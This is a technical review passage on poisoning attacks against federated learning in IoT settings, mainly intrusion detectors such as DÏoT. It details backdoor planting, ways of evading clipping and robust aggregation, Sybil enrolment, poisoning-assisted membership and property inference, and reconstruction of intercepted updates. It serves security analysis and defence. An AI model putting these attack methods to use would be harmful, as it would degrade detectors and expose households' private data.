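Planting a backdoor can take far fewer malicious clients than degrading the whole model. In earlier work cited by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a single malicious client made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen input every time, and another attack made a next-word model produce the attacker's text on more than 90% of triggered inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues' own reassuring results cover only untargeted attacks. They acknowledge that simple label flipping, which had no effect as an untargeted attack at realistic fractions of malicious clients, can insert a backdoor despite current defences.

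One reason is that an untargeted attack works against every honest update, while a backdoor affects inputs that honest clients rarely or never see, so their training tends not to correct it. The edge-case attack described by Zhang and colleagues deliberately exploits this by taking its poisoned examples from the rare end of the data, for instance digits from historical documents mixed in with modern ones.

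The attacker can plant the backdoor in one round by replacing the model, or build it up over many. In the one-round attack, it trains on ordinary and poisoned records together and adds a penalty for looking unusual:

loss = α · (error on both kinds of record) + (1 − α) · (distance from a normal update)

A larger α strengthens the backdoor but makes the malicious update easier to detect. The attacker then scales the update up by n/η. Norm clipping prevents this scaling, so the attacker has to take part repeatedly. Suppose the backdoored model is five clipping limits away from the current one and each round has 100 clients. The attacker can move the average by at most a hundredth of the limit each time it takes part, so it needs to take part in at least 500 rounds. With ten clients per round it needs at least 50, which a gateway that trains in every round reaches in 50 rounds. The edge-case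 attack keeps its update within the clipping limit in each round.

After the attacker leaves, the backdoor fades only when honest clients' training happens to change the weights it depends on. An attack called Neurotoxin slows this down by using the weights that honest training changes least. The attacker picks the weights with the smallest values in the global model's gradient and changes only those.

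How many rounds a backdoor survives depends on how much the honest clients' data keep changing the model, so there is no general figure. For small devices, when the attacker plants the backdoor probably matters at least as much. If an operator trains a model for a month and then installs it on sensors for several years, a backdoor planted in the last round will still be there when the sensors are replaced.

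## Poisoning in IoT deployments: the case of intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. It learns from the packets that devices send, so an attacker who takes over a camera or a smart plug also controls part of the detector's training data. An attacker has no such easy way to poison an image classifier on other people's phones.

### How DÏoT learns normal traffic

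Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018), in *DÏoT*, describe what they believe is the first system to use federated learning for detecting unusual network behaviour. Its clients are security gateways, the home routers through which IoT devices reach the internet. The server belongs to a service provider. The system trains a separate model for each type of device, because a kettle and a camera behave differently and each has only a few habits to learn. It works like this:

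1. The gateway identifies the type of a new device from its traffic, which takes about 30 minutes, and downloads the current model for that type.
2. It turns every packet into a symbol that combines seven properties, such as direction, length, protocol and the time since the previous packet.
3. A GRU estimates how probable each symbol is, given the 20 before it. A packet with a probability below 0.01 counts as anomalous.
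4. If more than half of 250 consecutive packets are anomalous, the gateway raises an alarm.
5. The gateways regularly retrain the model on the traffic they have collected, and the server averages the results, giving more weight to gateways with more traffic.

In a week-long test with 14 devices in real homes, DÏoT raised no false alarms. It also detected 95.6% of the attack traffic from five devices the researchers had infected with Mirai, malware that hijacks IoT devices to form a botnet, a network under one operator's control. Detection took about a quarter of a second on average. But when an infected device was just waiting for commands, DÏoT detected it only a third of the time.

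DÏoT needs no labels because it treats the traffic it collects as normal. This assumes that the gateway is trustworthy, and that devices leave the factory uncompromised and stay that way long enough for the model to learn their normal behavior. For a smart plug, learning took less than 25 hours of traffic, or 2.5 hours per home if ten homes contributed.

The assumption about gateways looks optimistic. One of the five devices that Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues infected with Mirai was a router, and they acknowledge that malicious users could tamper with the gateways in their own homes. The assumption about clean data covers only the initial training, and they note that an attacker could poison the model later, when the gateways retrain it.

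Firmware updates create another opening for poisoning because they change how a device behaves. If many gateways report alarms for the same type of device within a short time, the server can cancel the alarms and retrain the model on the new behaviour. A fast-spreading infection would look much the same from the server, so the researchers suggest that a human expert confirm each cancellation. If the expert mistakes an infection for an update, the model shared by the whole federation is trained to accept the malware.

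### Teaching the detector to accept malware

A team that included some of DÏoT's designers later attacked it through its retraining. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who controls devices behind some gateways but not the gateways themselves. A compromised device mixes a little malware traffic into its normal traffic. If the gateway raises no alarm, it adds all of this traffic to its training data, runs the training correctly, and sends the server a poisoned model.

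A little malware traffic can be enough to poison the model because a packet counts as anomalous only if its predicted probability is below a low threshold, 0.01. Suppose that a scanning packet follows a certain run of packets in 2 out of 100 cases in the training data. A well-fitted model gives the scanning packet a probability of about 0.02, so the packet counts as normal. Such sequences rarely occur at gateways without a compromised device, so updates from those gateways rarely correct the model.

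The experiments used recordings of normal traffic from 18 devices in a smart home and 28 in an office, along with Mirai traffic from five infected devices. The researchers first measured how much malware traffic could pass through a gateway undetected. Across 7,688 windows of 250 packets, the limit averaged 36.7% of the amount of normal traffic, or a little more than one malicious packet for every three normal ones. Although an alarm requires half the packets to be anomalous, the limit is this low probably because a malicious packet also makes the harmless packets after it look improbable.

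They then simulated 100 gateways that jointly train the model for a Netatmo weather station. The last column of the table gives the backdoor's success rate, the share of malicious traffic that the poisoned model accepts as normal.

| Gateways with a compromised device | Malicious traffic, relative to normal traffic | Defence at the server | Malicious traffic accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or fewer | Several levels | None | Less than 100% |
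| 20% | 35% | None | 100% |
| 25% | 20% | Clustering | 100% after three rounds |
| 25% | 30% | Clustering | The defence removes the poisoned models |
| 25% | 20% or more | Clipping and noise | 100% after four rounds |

The clustering defence sorts the gateways' models into two groups and discards the smaller one. The table shows that this narrows the attacker's options, although Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues conclude that existing defences don't stop their attack. They highlight a result with 35% malicious traffic, which is more than the defence tolerates and close to the level at which gateways themselves raise an alarm. The result with 20% malicious traffic is more convincing, though it requires a compromised device behind a quarter of all gateways.

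Clipping and noise did not stop the backdoor at any noise level tested, and the strongest noise made the detector wrongly flag 5.8% of normal traffic. In DÏoT's test homes, a false alarm rate of 0.67% would have meant about eight alarms a day. If the two studies count false alarms in the same way, 5.8% would mean about 70 a day, and most households would switch the detector off.

The simulation leaves out how the attacker gets in. DÏoT detected Mirai's preparations for infection in every run, after about 223 of more than 900 packets, so ordinary malware should trigger an alarm before it can poison anything. The attacker would need a way in that is harder to detect, or could connect its own devices, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues also allow. The weather station wasn't among the devices that the DÏoT team infected, so the malware traffic in this experiment presumably came from cameras,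 plugs and a router. Malware on a real weather station might behave differently.

An attacker might also need fewer gateways than the table suggests, because the server gives more weight to gateways with more traffic. Suppose 5 of 100 gateways each have a compromised device that sends ten times its usual traffic by repeating its ordinary messages. Those five gateways then have 50/145, or 34%, of the total weight. The experiment didn't test this, because it gave every gateway about 3,000 packets. The cap on records per client that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest would prevent this gain in weight, because the gateways here are honest.

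### Attackers who control the clients

DÏoT learns from unlabelled traffic, while other detectors learn from traffic labelled as harmless or malicious. A hijacked camera usually can't change those labels, so the attacker has to control the client or another part of the system that prepares the client's data.

*Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) tested such attackers on N-BaIoT, a set of traffic recorded from nine commercial devices, some of it while they were infected with Mirai or BASHLITE, a similar botnet. Each of eight clients held the data of one device, and the researchers kept the ninth for testing. They repeated every experiment 45 times with one, two or three malicious clients.

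They tried one kind of data poisoning, in which malicious clients flip all their labels, and two kinds of model poisoning. In the gradient factor attack, a malicious client multiplies its gradient by a negative number to reverse the direction of training. With one attacker among eight clients, the number is −15, because (7 − 15) / 8 = −1. In the model cancelling attack, which requires no data, the client sends back the global model multiplied by −7. The seven honest clients send models close to the global one, so the average cancels almost everything the model has learned. For three attackers, the paper gives a multiplier of −5/2, but its formula gives −5/3, so either the number is a misprint or the attack overshot.

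With plain averaging, a single malicious client using either kind of model poisoning made the detector give the same answer for all traffic. The median did best overall but was unreliable. With one malicious client, its average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are right, was 90% under label flipping and 92% under model cancelling. In both cases, though, at least one of the 45 runs scored zero. With three clients flipping labels, the median's average score fell to about 14%, and plain averaging did better. Rey and colleagues attribute much of the variation to which client was malicious. In a federation this small, each client may be the only one with data on a particular device, so the median can easily discard information the detector needs.

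Robust aggregation also protects only the weights, but clients in this framework share other numbers. In the version that learns from unlabelled traffic, each client computes an alarm threshold, and the server averages the thresholds. If seven clients send 0.02 and an attacker sends 8, the average is about 1.02, roughly fifty times too high, and the detector stops raising alarms even though the model is unchanged. The clients also agree on the minimum and maximum of every input feature. A false maximum a thousand times too large would compress everyone's real values into a thousandth of the range. Rey and colleagues tested attacks only on the labelled version, and altered only labels or model updates. Taking the median of the thresholds would be a simple improvement.

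Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*, studied attackers who want to cause false alarms. Their malicious clients relabel 60% of normal traffic as an attack. The attacker can also access the models on the server and knock honest clients offline. The settings list 100 clients, with 3, 7 or 15 malicious participants, but the published results cover only ten participants, of which none, three or seven are malicious. The table shows the accuracy in the last four of ten rounds for a detector that distinguishes normal traffic from 14 kinds of attack.

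| Data | Malicious clients out of ten | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 0 | 94.6% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| IID | 3 | 80.9% | 92.8% | 20.9% | 94.3% |
| IID | 7 | 5.1% | 85.9% | 7.6% | 86.0% |
| Non-IID | 0 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Non-IID | 3 | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Non-IID | 7 | 93.5% | 75.7% | 94.0% | 30.0% |

The accuracy swings too widely between rounds for any single round to measure the damage, and the researchers don't explain the swings. The paper's summary compares accuracy in the last round with and without an attack, and reports a fall to 86% with IID data and to 30% with non-IID data. These figures suggest that non-IID data make the attack much worse, but one round earlier the figures were 7.6% and 94.0%, which would suggest the opposite.

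The results show that final accuracy can hide failures in earlier rounds. With three malicious clients and IID data, the detector's final accuracy was within a percentage point of normal, but one round earlier it had been only about 20%. An operator who sends every new model straight to the gateways would occasionally send a broken one. A simpler detector that only separates normal traffic from attacks ended at 100% accuracy in every setting, even with seven malicious clients.

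### Newer experiments

Studies from 2026 mostly test defences, often against attackers weaker than a botnet. Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, encrypt the updates and track how each client's updates change over time to spot poisoned ones. They report up to 99% accuracy on N-BaIoT and test with up to half of the clients malicious. But they assume that malicious clients don't collude, and they leave out sophisticated adaptive attacks, which react to the defence. Devices in a botnet would normally collude, because a single operator can give them all the same instructions.

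The type of model also matters. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three clients flips labels, and the shared detector's accuracy stays close to its normal 99.96%, even without a defence. The detector is a forest of decision trees that vote on each classification. A client can't multiply a vote by −7 as it can a set of weights, so a forest should resist scaled updates better than an averaged neural network. The experiment doesn't test this, and it uses a general network dataset, CICIDS2017. The attacker's own model becomes much less accurate, so a server that tests every client's model would detect it, but a server that uses secure aggregation can't test individual models.

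Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested defences that, like FLTrust, compare clients with a small set of trusted data. They used three intrusion datasets and kept the trusted data separate from the clients' data. Consistent with the earlier finding about clipping and noise, training with differential privacy at ε from 0.3 to 16 reduced accuracy only slightly but didn't stop the backdoor. They report that scoring the clients' internal representations doesn't suppress the backdoor either. Using knowledge of the trigger does, but an operator normally doesn't have that knowledge.

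### From infected devices to malicious clients

The experiments on intrusion detection assume far larger malicious fractions than the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning on phones. These fractions range from 12.5% of clients in the smallest test by Rey and colleagues to 70% in the largest by Ferrag and colleagues. Even *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, which aims to use practical assumptions, tests backdoors at poisoning ratios of 1 to 10%.

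Attackers can take over large numbers of IoT devices to build botnets. The slides for *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020), which presents an attack on DÏoT, report that Mirai infected more than 145,000 devices. Mirai dates from 2016, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of botnets today.

The number of infected devices can also overstate the number of malicious clients, because several infected devices in one home affect only one gateway, and only gateways in the same federation matter. Suppose that 145,000 infected devices are each in a different home, and that 1% of those homes, or 1,450, belong to one provider's federation. If a fifth of the infected devices are cameras of one model, 290 of the provider's gateways have an infected camera. If 10,000 of its gateways train the detection model for that camera,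 the malicious fraction is 2.9%. That is 29 times the limit for phones, but less than the 5% at which the attack on DÏoT became weaker.

The example also shows why an average across all devices is misleading. Malware exploits flaws in particular products, often an easily guessed default password, so infections cluster on a few products. Five of the 33 devices in the DÏoT laboratory were vulnerable to Mirai. A system that trains one model per device type concentrates the infected devices in the federations for those types, while the models for other devices stay clean.

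*Federated Art Chase* (2026) similarly found, in an experiment with images, that the success of label flipping depended on the share of the targeted class's data that the attacker relabelled, not on the share of clients that were malicious. In one test, half of the clients were malicious and achieved almost nothing. In another, malicious clients made up 30% of the total but held 64% of the targeted class's images, and they made the model misclassify 12.6% of that class. The equivalent attacker on an intrusion detector would control few gateways but most examples of a rare device or a rare kind of traffic.

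The limits for phones therefore don't carry over to IoT federations in general. They may roughly hold for most device types at a national provider with millions of gateways and many uninfected homes. Compromising a device behind 20% of the gateways still seems difficult at that scale, unless malware spreads through a single popular product. In a federation of eight clients or a model for a rare appliance, the attacker may need to control only one or a few gateways.

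### Fake clients, enrolment and attestation

*CARVY-FL* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who compromise real clients and those who add fake ones, known as a Sybil attack. A Sybil attack can give the attacker a large share of the clients without compromising any real ones.

If a federation has n honest clients and the attacker wants a fraction q of the total, it must add

s = q · n / (1 − q)

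fake clients. To reach 20% among 10,000 honest gateways, it needs 2,500. To reach 20% among the 40 gateways that train the model for a rare appliance, it needs ten.

At enrolment, the server decides who may join. A manufacturer can put a unique secret key in every gateway and keep a registry of the matching public keys, so that the server accepts only one client per key. This stops an attacker from inventing gateways in software or using a key copied from one gateway for many clients. But an attacker can still buy real gateways. If a gateway and an appliance together cost, say, $100, the ten clients in the example cost $1,000, and each has a valid key. A provider can make this harder by tying every client to a subscription and an address, but it then collects more personal data, which conflicts somewhat with the privacy aim of federated learning.

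Remote attestation checks what software a client is running. Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues suggest it as a way of protecting the gateways in DÏoT. In a typical design, it works like this:

1. The server sends the gateway a random number.
2. A protected part of the gateway's hardware computes a hash of the running software and signs it together with the random number, using a key that never leaves the hardware.
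3. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved versions.

The random number prevents the gateway from replaying an old answer. Attestation would be a strong obstacle to the model poisoning that Rey and colleagues tested, because a client needs altered software to multiply its update by −15 or −7. Attestation requires suitable hardware, which cheap gateways may lack, and an up-to-date list of approved software.

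The attack on DÏoT would pass this check and every enrolment check, because the gateways are genuine and run the approved software. Attestation confirms how a gateway trains, but not whether an attacker has manipulated the traffic it trains on. Extending attestation to cameras and plugs would reveal altered software on them, but these devices usually have the least hardware to spare. It still wouldn't reveal physical tampering with what a sensor measures.

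### Known cases

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone poisoning a deployed IoT federation, but the evidence is limited. Wan and colleagues said they knew of no widely reported attack, but that was at the end of 2023, almost three years ago. The closest real case they mention is a spam filter at Google, which attackers poisoned by sending it malicious emails. The filter wasn't federated, but the case shows that attackers do exploit systems that learn from data outsiders can supply. Their other example is Canon printers that kept Wi-Fi passwords in memory after a reset, which could let an attacker into a home network but doesn't involve a backdoor in a model.

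A lack of reports is weak evidence, because a backdoored detector fails to raise an alarm when it should. An operator can check for such a backdoor by running recorded malware traffic through every new global model before sending it out. This test would expose the backdoor in the DÏoT experiments, which lets Mirai traffic through, but not a backdoor for malware that nobody has recorded yet.

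## Poisoning that makes other clients' data leak

A client can also poison the shared model to learn about other clients' data. It normally gets only a weak signal about that data, because it sees the combined model and not the individual updates. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase, 2022) was the first study of poisoning as a way to make a model leak more, although not in a federated setting.

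The method works because a record changes a model more when the model is wrong about it. If a classifier gives a record's correct label a probability of 0.95, the gradient at that output is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. If an attacker first pushes the probability down to 0.3, the gradient is −0.7, and the record changes the weights about 14 times as much the next time an honest client trains on it. The attacker can look for this larger change in the next global models, or check later whether the model predicts the record correctly again. Both checks need only the global model, which every client receives, so secure aggregation doesn't prevent the attack.

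### Revealing a property

In the attack by Mahloujifar and colleagues, the attacker wants to learn how common a property is in the training data. Suppose a model trains on data from 1,000 homes, and the attacker wants to know whether about 100 or about 300 of them have an electric car. In the honest data, homes with an electric car are labeled A. The attacker adds 200 false records of such homes, labeled B. If the honest data contain 100 homes with an electric car, most records of these homes are now labeled B, and a model that follows the majority will predict B for them. If the honest data contain 300, it will predict A. The attacker can therefore distinguish the two cases with a single query to the trained model.

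Clients' data can change during federated training. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) explains that this weakens a passive attack, because the sensitive property the attacker is looking for appears unpredictably and the updates become harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues designed their poisoning-assisted attack for this case. The attacker is a client that wants to find out whether and when the property has appeared in the other clients' data. It poisons the shared model so that the decision boundary is wrong for records with that property. The error stays while no honest client has such records. Once one does, its training moves the boundary back, and the attacker can look for that change in the global model.

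This attack damages the model on every record with the property, so it is easier to hide when the property is rare. If accuracy on those records falls from 95% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by about 2 points when 5% of records have the property, and by 13.5 points when 30% do. An operator would probably notice the 13.5-point drop.

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) describes a property inference attack that requires the attacker to alter the target client's own data. A hijacked smart plug can do this if its gateway trains on the traffic it sends, as in DÏoT. In *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (2023), a malicious client raises the loss on a class of records so that they stand out in the combined update, and then reconstructs them. The client blends its poisoned update with ordinary updates to get past robust aggregation.

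### Revealing whether a client trained on a record

In Nasr and colleagues' active attack, a client raised the loss on a candidate record and checked whether later training lowered it again. Newer attacks usually raise the loss by training on the record with a wrong label.

Suppose the model gives the record's true label a probability of 88%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2, and the attacker lowers the log-odds by 0.4 in every round. If no honest client has the record, the log-odds reach −2 after ten rounds and the probability falls to 12%. If a client does have the record, its training raises the log-odds again, and by more when the probability is lower. If the increase per round is 2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability, the two changes cancel at p = 0.8. The model still classifies the record correctly, so the attacker labels it a member.

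Robust aggregation may discard such an update. AgrEvader, a 2023 attack, tries to avoid this by mixing the gradients of the mislabelled records with ordinary gradients, so that the combined update stays close to the honest ones. Its designers had found that aggregation rules that combine each weight separately, such as the median, failed against earlier attacks of this kind, while rules that discard whole suspicious updates mostly worked. They tested AgrEvader on five datasets and reported attack accuracies from 72.8% on CIFAR-10 to 97.8% on the Texas hospital records. Its accuracy was on average about 14 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack.

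Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, use angles instead of distances. Their attack, FedPoisonMIA, works like this:

1. The attacker gives its candidate records random wrong labels and computes the gradient.
2. It picks correctly labelled records one at a time to form a second, masking gradient.
3. It scales the first gradient by a factor α and adds the second. It chooses α and the masking records to make the result point as far away from the honest updates as it can, with one limit: no angle between the result and an honest update may exceed the largest angle between two honest updates.
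4. It sends the result, and later labels a candidate a member if the global model still classifies it correctly.

The title refers to what happens at the server, which may discard an honest client's update as the outlier and keep the false one. The limit in step 3 is loose if honest updates vary a lot. Suppose each honest update is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and its own random part of length 2, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Any two honest updates are then about 78° apart. If an attacker keeps the shared part and adds its own push of length 2, at right angles to all the other parts, its update is also about 78° from each honest one. The attacker's push can therefore be twice as long as the part the honest clients agree on.

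In the main experiments, one of ten clients was malicious, 80% of clients took part in each round, and the attacker tested 300 candidate records. Half the candidates were members, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for IID data and plain averaging, and its last two columns show the global model's accuracy on its normal task.

| Data | Passive attack | Gradient ascent | AgrEvader | FedPoisonMIA | Model accuracy, passive attack | Model accuracy, FedPoisonMIA |
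|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 64.3% | 82.6% | 80.4% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 58.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% | 91.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| STL10 images | 61.7% | 80.7% | 79.7% | 90.0% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| FER2013 faces | 63.0% | 82.3% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

Poisoning improved on the passive attack by 25 to 33 points, but several experimental choices make the gain look larger than it would be in practice. The passive attack is a weak baseline because it only checks whether the model classifies a record correctly. The poisoning attacker also sees every honest client's update, which an ordinary client can't. With that access, it could run the reference test by Zhu and colleagues without poisoning anything. Finally, the accuracies come from each attack's best round, and a real attacker wouldn't know which round that was.

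False alarms are a problem here too. On the hospital records, FedPoisonMIA found every member but also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the non-members as members. If only 1% of the records tested were members, about 95% of its positive results would be wrong.

Mo and colleagues also used the hospital records to test an attacker that sees only its own clients' updates. Its accuracy was 3 to 9 points lower, depending on the aggregation rule and the data. But this attacker controlled 10 of 50 clients instead of 1 of 10, so the test doesn't separate the effect of knowing less from the effect of doubling the fraction of malicious clients.

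AgrEvader did worse in these experiments than its designers reported, and on three of the four datasets it did slightly worse than plain gradient ascent. The same was true when the server used the median. But it did better than gradient ascent on the hospital records (90.3% compared with 83.3%) when the server used the defence by Fang and colleagues that tests updates on clean data.

### How much damage gives the attack away?

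Stronger poisoning makes the model leak more, but the server is also more likely to notice it. In the table, FedPoisonMIA reduced the model's accuracy by 0.4 to 2.9 points. An operator is unlikely to notice the drop, partly because the damage is concentrated on 300 records that probably aren't in the operator's test data.

Even these small losses could well be due to chance. In one of the experiments with uneven data, on STL10, the model scored 59.4% under FedPoisonMIA and 53.2% under the passive attack, and poisoning shouldn't improve a model by six points.

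An attacker can be less visible by testing fewer candidates at a time. The attack became less accurate as the number of candidates rose from 100 to 500, so checking a long list takes longer or needs more malicious clients. With three malicious clients out of ten, accuracy on the hospital records was close to 100%, except under the defence that Mo and colleagues propose.

That defence, Angular Trimmed-mean (ATM), calculates each update's average angle to all the others, discards the 2b updates with the largest averages and takes the mean of the rest. The server has to choose b. The table shows how well ATM limits FedPoisonMIA on IID data. The last two columns give the model's accuracy on non-IID data when updates arrive up to five rounds late and the attacker is passive.

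| Data | Attack accuracy, plain averaging | Attack accuracy, median | Attack accuracy, ATM | Model accuracy, late updates, plain averaging | Model accuracy, late updates, ATM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 89.7% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 57.2% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 91.3% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| STL10 images | 90.0% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 47.9% |
| FER2013 faces | 93.3% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 56.1% | 52.8% |

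ATM weakens the attack, but the attack still does far better than guessing, and on the images ATM improves on the median by only three or four points. Mo and colleagues say that ATM doesn't compromise the training of the global model, which is roughly right when updates arrive on time. But the last two columns show losses of 3 to 15 points with late updates and uneven data, which are normal in a sensor network. A rule that discards updates pointing in unusual directions will tend to discard updates from unusual households.

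They also tested an adaptive attacker that knows about ATM. On the hospital records it reached only 74.3% against ATM, less than the 80.3% of FedPoisonMIA, which doesn't use knowledge of the defence. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so this result suggests that the adaptive attack was weak rather than that the defence is strong. The convergence theorem for ATM doesn't show that the defence is strong either, because it bounds the angles of the remaining updates, not what an attacker can infer.

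Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks*, propose another robust rule, InferGuard, to defend against clients that try to infer the distribution of other clients' training data. They report that it outperformed ten other methods on five benchmark datasets and withstood strong adaptive attacks.

### Whether an IoT attacker can meet the conditions

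According to Raj P V and colleagues, membership and property inference need many rounds and additional knowledge, whereas reconstruction can succeed in a single round. Poisoning adds rounds because the attacker has to alter the model, wait for honest clients to train on it, and then examine the result.

In the experiments by Mo and colleagues, the attacker took part in about four rounds out of five. In a federation of 10,000 meters with random cohorts of 100, one hijacked meter would take part on average once in 100 rounds, or eight times in a run of 800. The target household would take part just as rarely, so its correction might come 100 rounds after the push. By then, other households' training may have undone the push, though it might also survive, since AgrEvader's designers found that the effect of poisoned records rarely fades. The attacker would need 100 meters to have an average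 of one in each cohort, and 1,000 to match the malicious fraction in the experiments.

An attacker that rarely participates also gets less precise information. If it receives the global model only when the server selects it, the difference between one copy and the next combines about 10,000 updates. With one round a day, an attacker using Wang and colleagues' method could tell when a home in the federation bought an electric car only to within about 100 days, and it wouldn't learn which home it was.

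None of this protects a factory with ten or twenty gateways that train in every round. This setup closely resembles the experiments, and one hijacked gateway would see every global model. Late updates don't help much either. With IID data and plain averaging, FedPoisonMIA lost only 1 to 3 points of accuracy when updates arrived up to five rounds late. Adding honest clients does help. With one attacker, FedPoisonMIA became less accurate as the federation grew from 8 to 30 clients, though it was still more accurate than the other attacks.

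For membership inference, an attacker also needs candidate records, and there are few ways to get a meter's readings without access to the meter. Luan, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning-Assisted Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, point out that existing attacks become much weaker when malicious clients know neither the target model nor the honest clients' training data. Property inference is the more realistic threat to households, because an attacker could record the labelled examples in their own home.

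### What the benchmarks leave untested

Three of the four datasets in *Find a Scapegoat* contain images. The AgrEvader experiments used a wider range of data, including shopping records, location histories and genetic data, but none of these are series of sensor readings.

Similar sensor readings should hamper passive membership tests, and they could also mislead a poisoning attacker. In the earlier example, the model's probability for the correct label of a record that no client held fell to 12%. Suppose the honest clients hold many similar records, such as the load curves of other ordinary Tuesdays, which together counter the attack with a force of 1 × (1 − p). The probability then settles at 60%, the model still gets the record right, and the attacker wrongly labels it a member. This error should be less likely with photographs of different dogs, which vary far more than one home's weekdays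 do. Records of unusual days should also remain exposed, because fewer records resemble them.

Forecasting models have no correct class for the attacker to check. An attacker could instead pair a real morning with a false afternoon, train on that, and then measure the forecast error for the true afternoon. This should work in principle, but nobody seems to have tried it. The attacker would have to choose an error threshold, which depends on how predictable the household is.

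The hospital records are the closest of the four datasets to sensor data, because they are tables and the model is fully connected. They are also the only dataset in the main experiments on which uneven data never reduced FedPoisonMIA's accuracy. Under ATM, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 85.3% with uneven data, so operators shouldn't count on differences between households for protection.

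## Eavesdropping on updates and on encrypted traffic

How much an eavesdropper learns depends mainly on whether it can read the updates. Li and colleagues consider the risk greatest where updates are sent in plain text or with weak encryption, and cite a study of drones in which eavesdroppers could deduce raw data from the drones' shared parameters. Strong encryption prevents this, but an outsider can still see the size and timing of messages.

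### Where the encryption ends

A phone normally sends its update to the server over one encrypted connection, but a sensor's update may first cross a local radio link, a gateway and a message broker, any of which can expose it.

On Wi-Fi networks that use the older WPA2 standard with a shared password, anyone who knows the password and records a device joining can decrypt that device's traffic. Devices on a Zigbee network, a low-power radio standard common in smart homes, normally share one network key. An attacker who extracts this key from a light bulb can read what a meter on the same network sends, unless the devices add a second layer of encryption. LoRaWAN, a long-range radio standard for sensors, protects data better because each device encrypts its data with a key that the radio gateways don't have.

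Gateways are another weak point. Small devices often use lighter protocols than internet servers do, so the gateway may have to decrypt a message to translate it. The update is then readable in the gateway's memory, and also on the next link if the gateway doesn't encrypt it again.

Many IoT systems use a broker, a server that receives messages on named topics and forwards them to each topic's subscribers. MQTT, the most common protocol for this, doesn't encrypt messages itself and relies on the underlying connection to do so. If that connection isn't encrypted, anyone along the route can read the updates. If the broker also doesn't check who subscribes, an attacker anywhere on the internet can subscribe to all topics and receive every update and every global model, without access to any of the links. It is unclear how many federated systems have these gaps.

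In Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects websites, the device checks the server's certificate and the two sides agree on fresh keys. They then encrypt every message and attach a tag that reveals tampering. TLS needs a connection that delivers everything in order, while Datagram TLS (DTLS) gives similar protection where messages can get lost or arrive out of order, as they do on many sensor networks. Both protect data only between the two ends of a connection, so a gateway at one end can read everything.

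OSCORE protects the message instead of the connection. It works with CoAP, a web-like protocol for small devices, and encrypts everything in a message except what a relay needs to pass it on, so a gateway can forward an update but cannot read it. MQTT clients can get a similar result by encrypting the update before sending it to the broker, using a key that only they and the server have.

| Protection | Who can still read the update |
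|---|---|
| Wi-Fi or Zigbee encryption only | The access point or hub, anyone on the links beyond it, and often other devices on the same network |
| TLS or DTLS as far as the gateway | The gateway, and anyone beyond it if the next link is unprotected |
| TLS as far as the broker | The broker and every subscriber it admits |
| TLS, DTLS or OSCORE all the way to the server | The server |

A stolen key can also expose old traffic. Small devices often share a pre-installed key with the server so that they don't have to handle certificates. In the simplest protocols of this kind, each session's keys depend only on the shared key and on values that the two sides send openly. An attacker who records a meter's traffic for a year and then extracts its key can decrypt all of it. Protocols in which the two sides also exchange temporary keys prevent this, which matters for a meter that hangs unattended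 on an outside wall.

### Rebuilding the model a client would have trained alone

An outsider who can read both directions of a client's traffic sees as much of that client as an honest-but-curious server does, and can try any of the server's passive attacks, including inverting a captured update. By listening for many rounds, the outsider can also reconstruct the client's local model, which is the model the client would have trained on its own data alone. Driouich, Neglia and colleagues (2022), in *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses*, explain that the local model reveals more about the client's records because it fits them much more closely than the exchanged models do. The global model mixes the data of many clients, and the model a client sends back is only a few steps away from the global one.

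A client wouldn't change a model that already fits its data as well as possible, so the attacker looks for the model at which the client's change would be zero. Suppose a model has one weight, the client's best value for it is 3.0, and local training always closes 40% of the gap between the received weight and that value. In one round the client receives 2.0 and sends back 2.4, a change of 0.4. In another it receives 2.5 and sends back 2.7, a change of 0.2. The change fell by 0.2 when the received weight rose by 0.5, so it will reach zero after a further rise of 0.5, at 3.0.

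For a linear model with d weights and a squared-error loss, the client's change after any number of local steps on its full dataset is

change = −A · (w − w\*)

where w is the model it received, w\* is its local model, and A is a d × d matrix that depends on its data, learning rate and number of steps. The attacker knows neither A nor w\*, which leaves d² + d unknown numbers. Each exchange gives d equations, so d + 1 exchanges are enough to recover w\* exactly. Driouich and colleagues also prove that, when clients take one step per round, the number of messages an attacker needs must grow in proportion to d.

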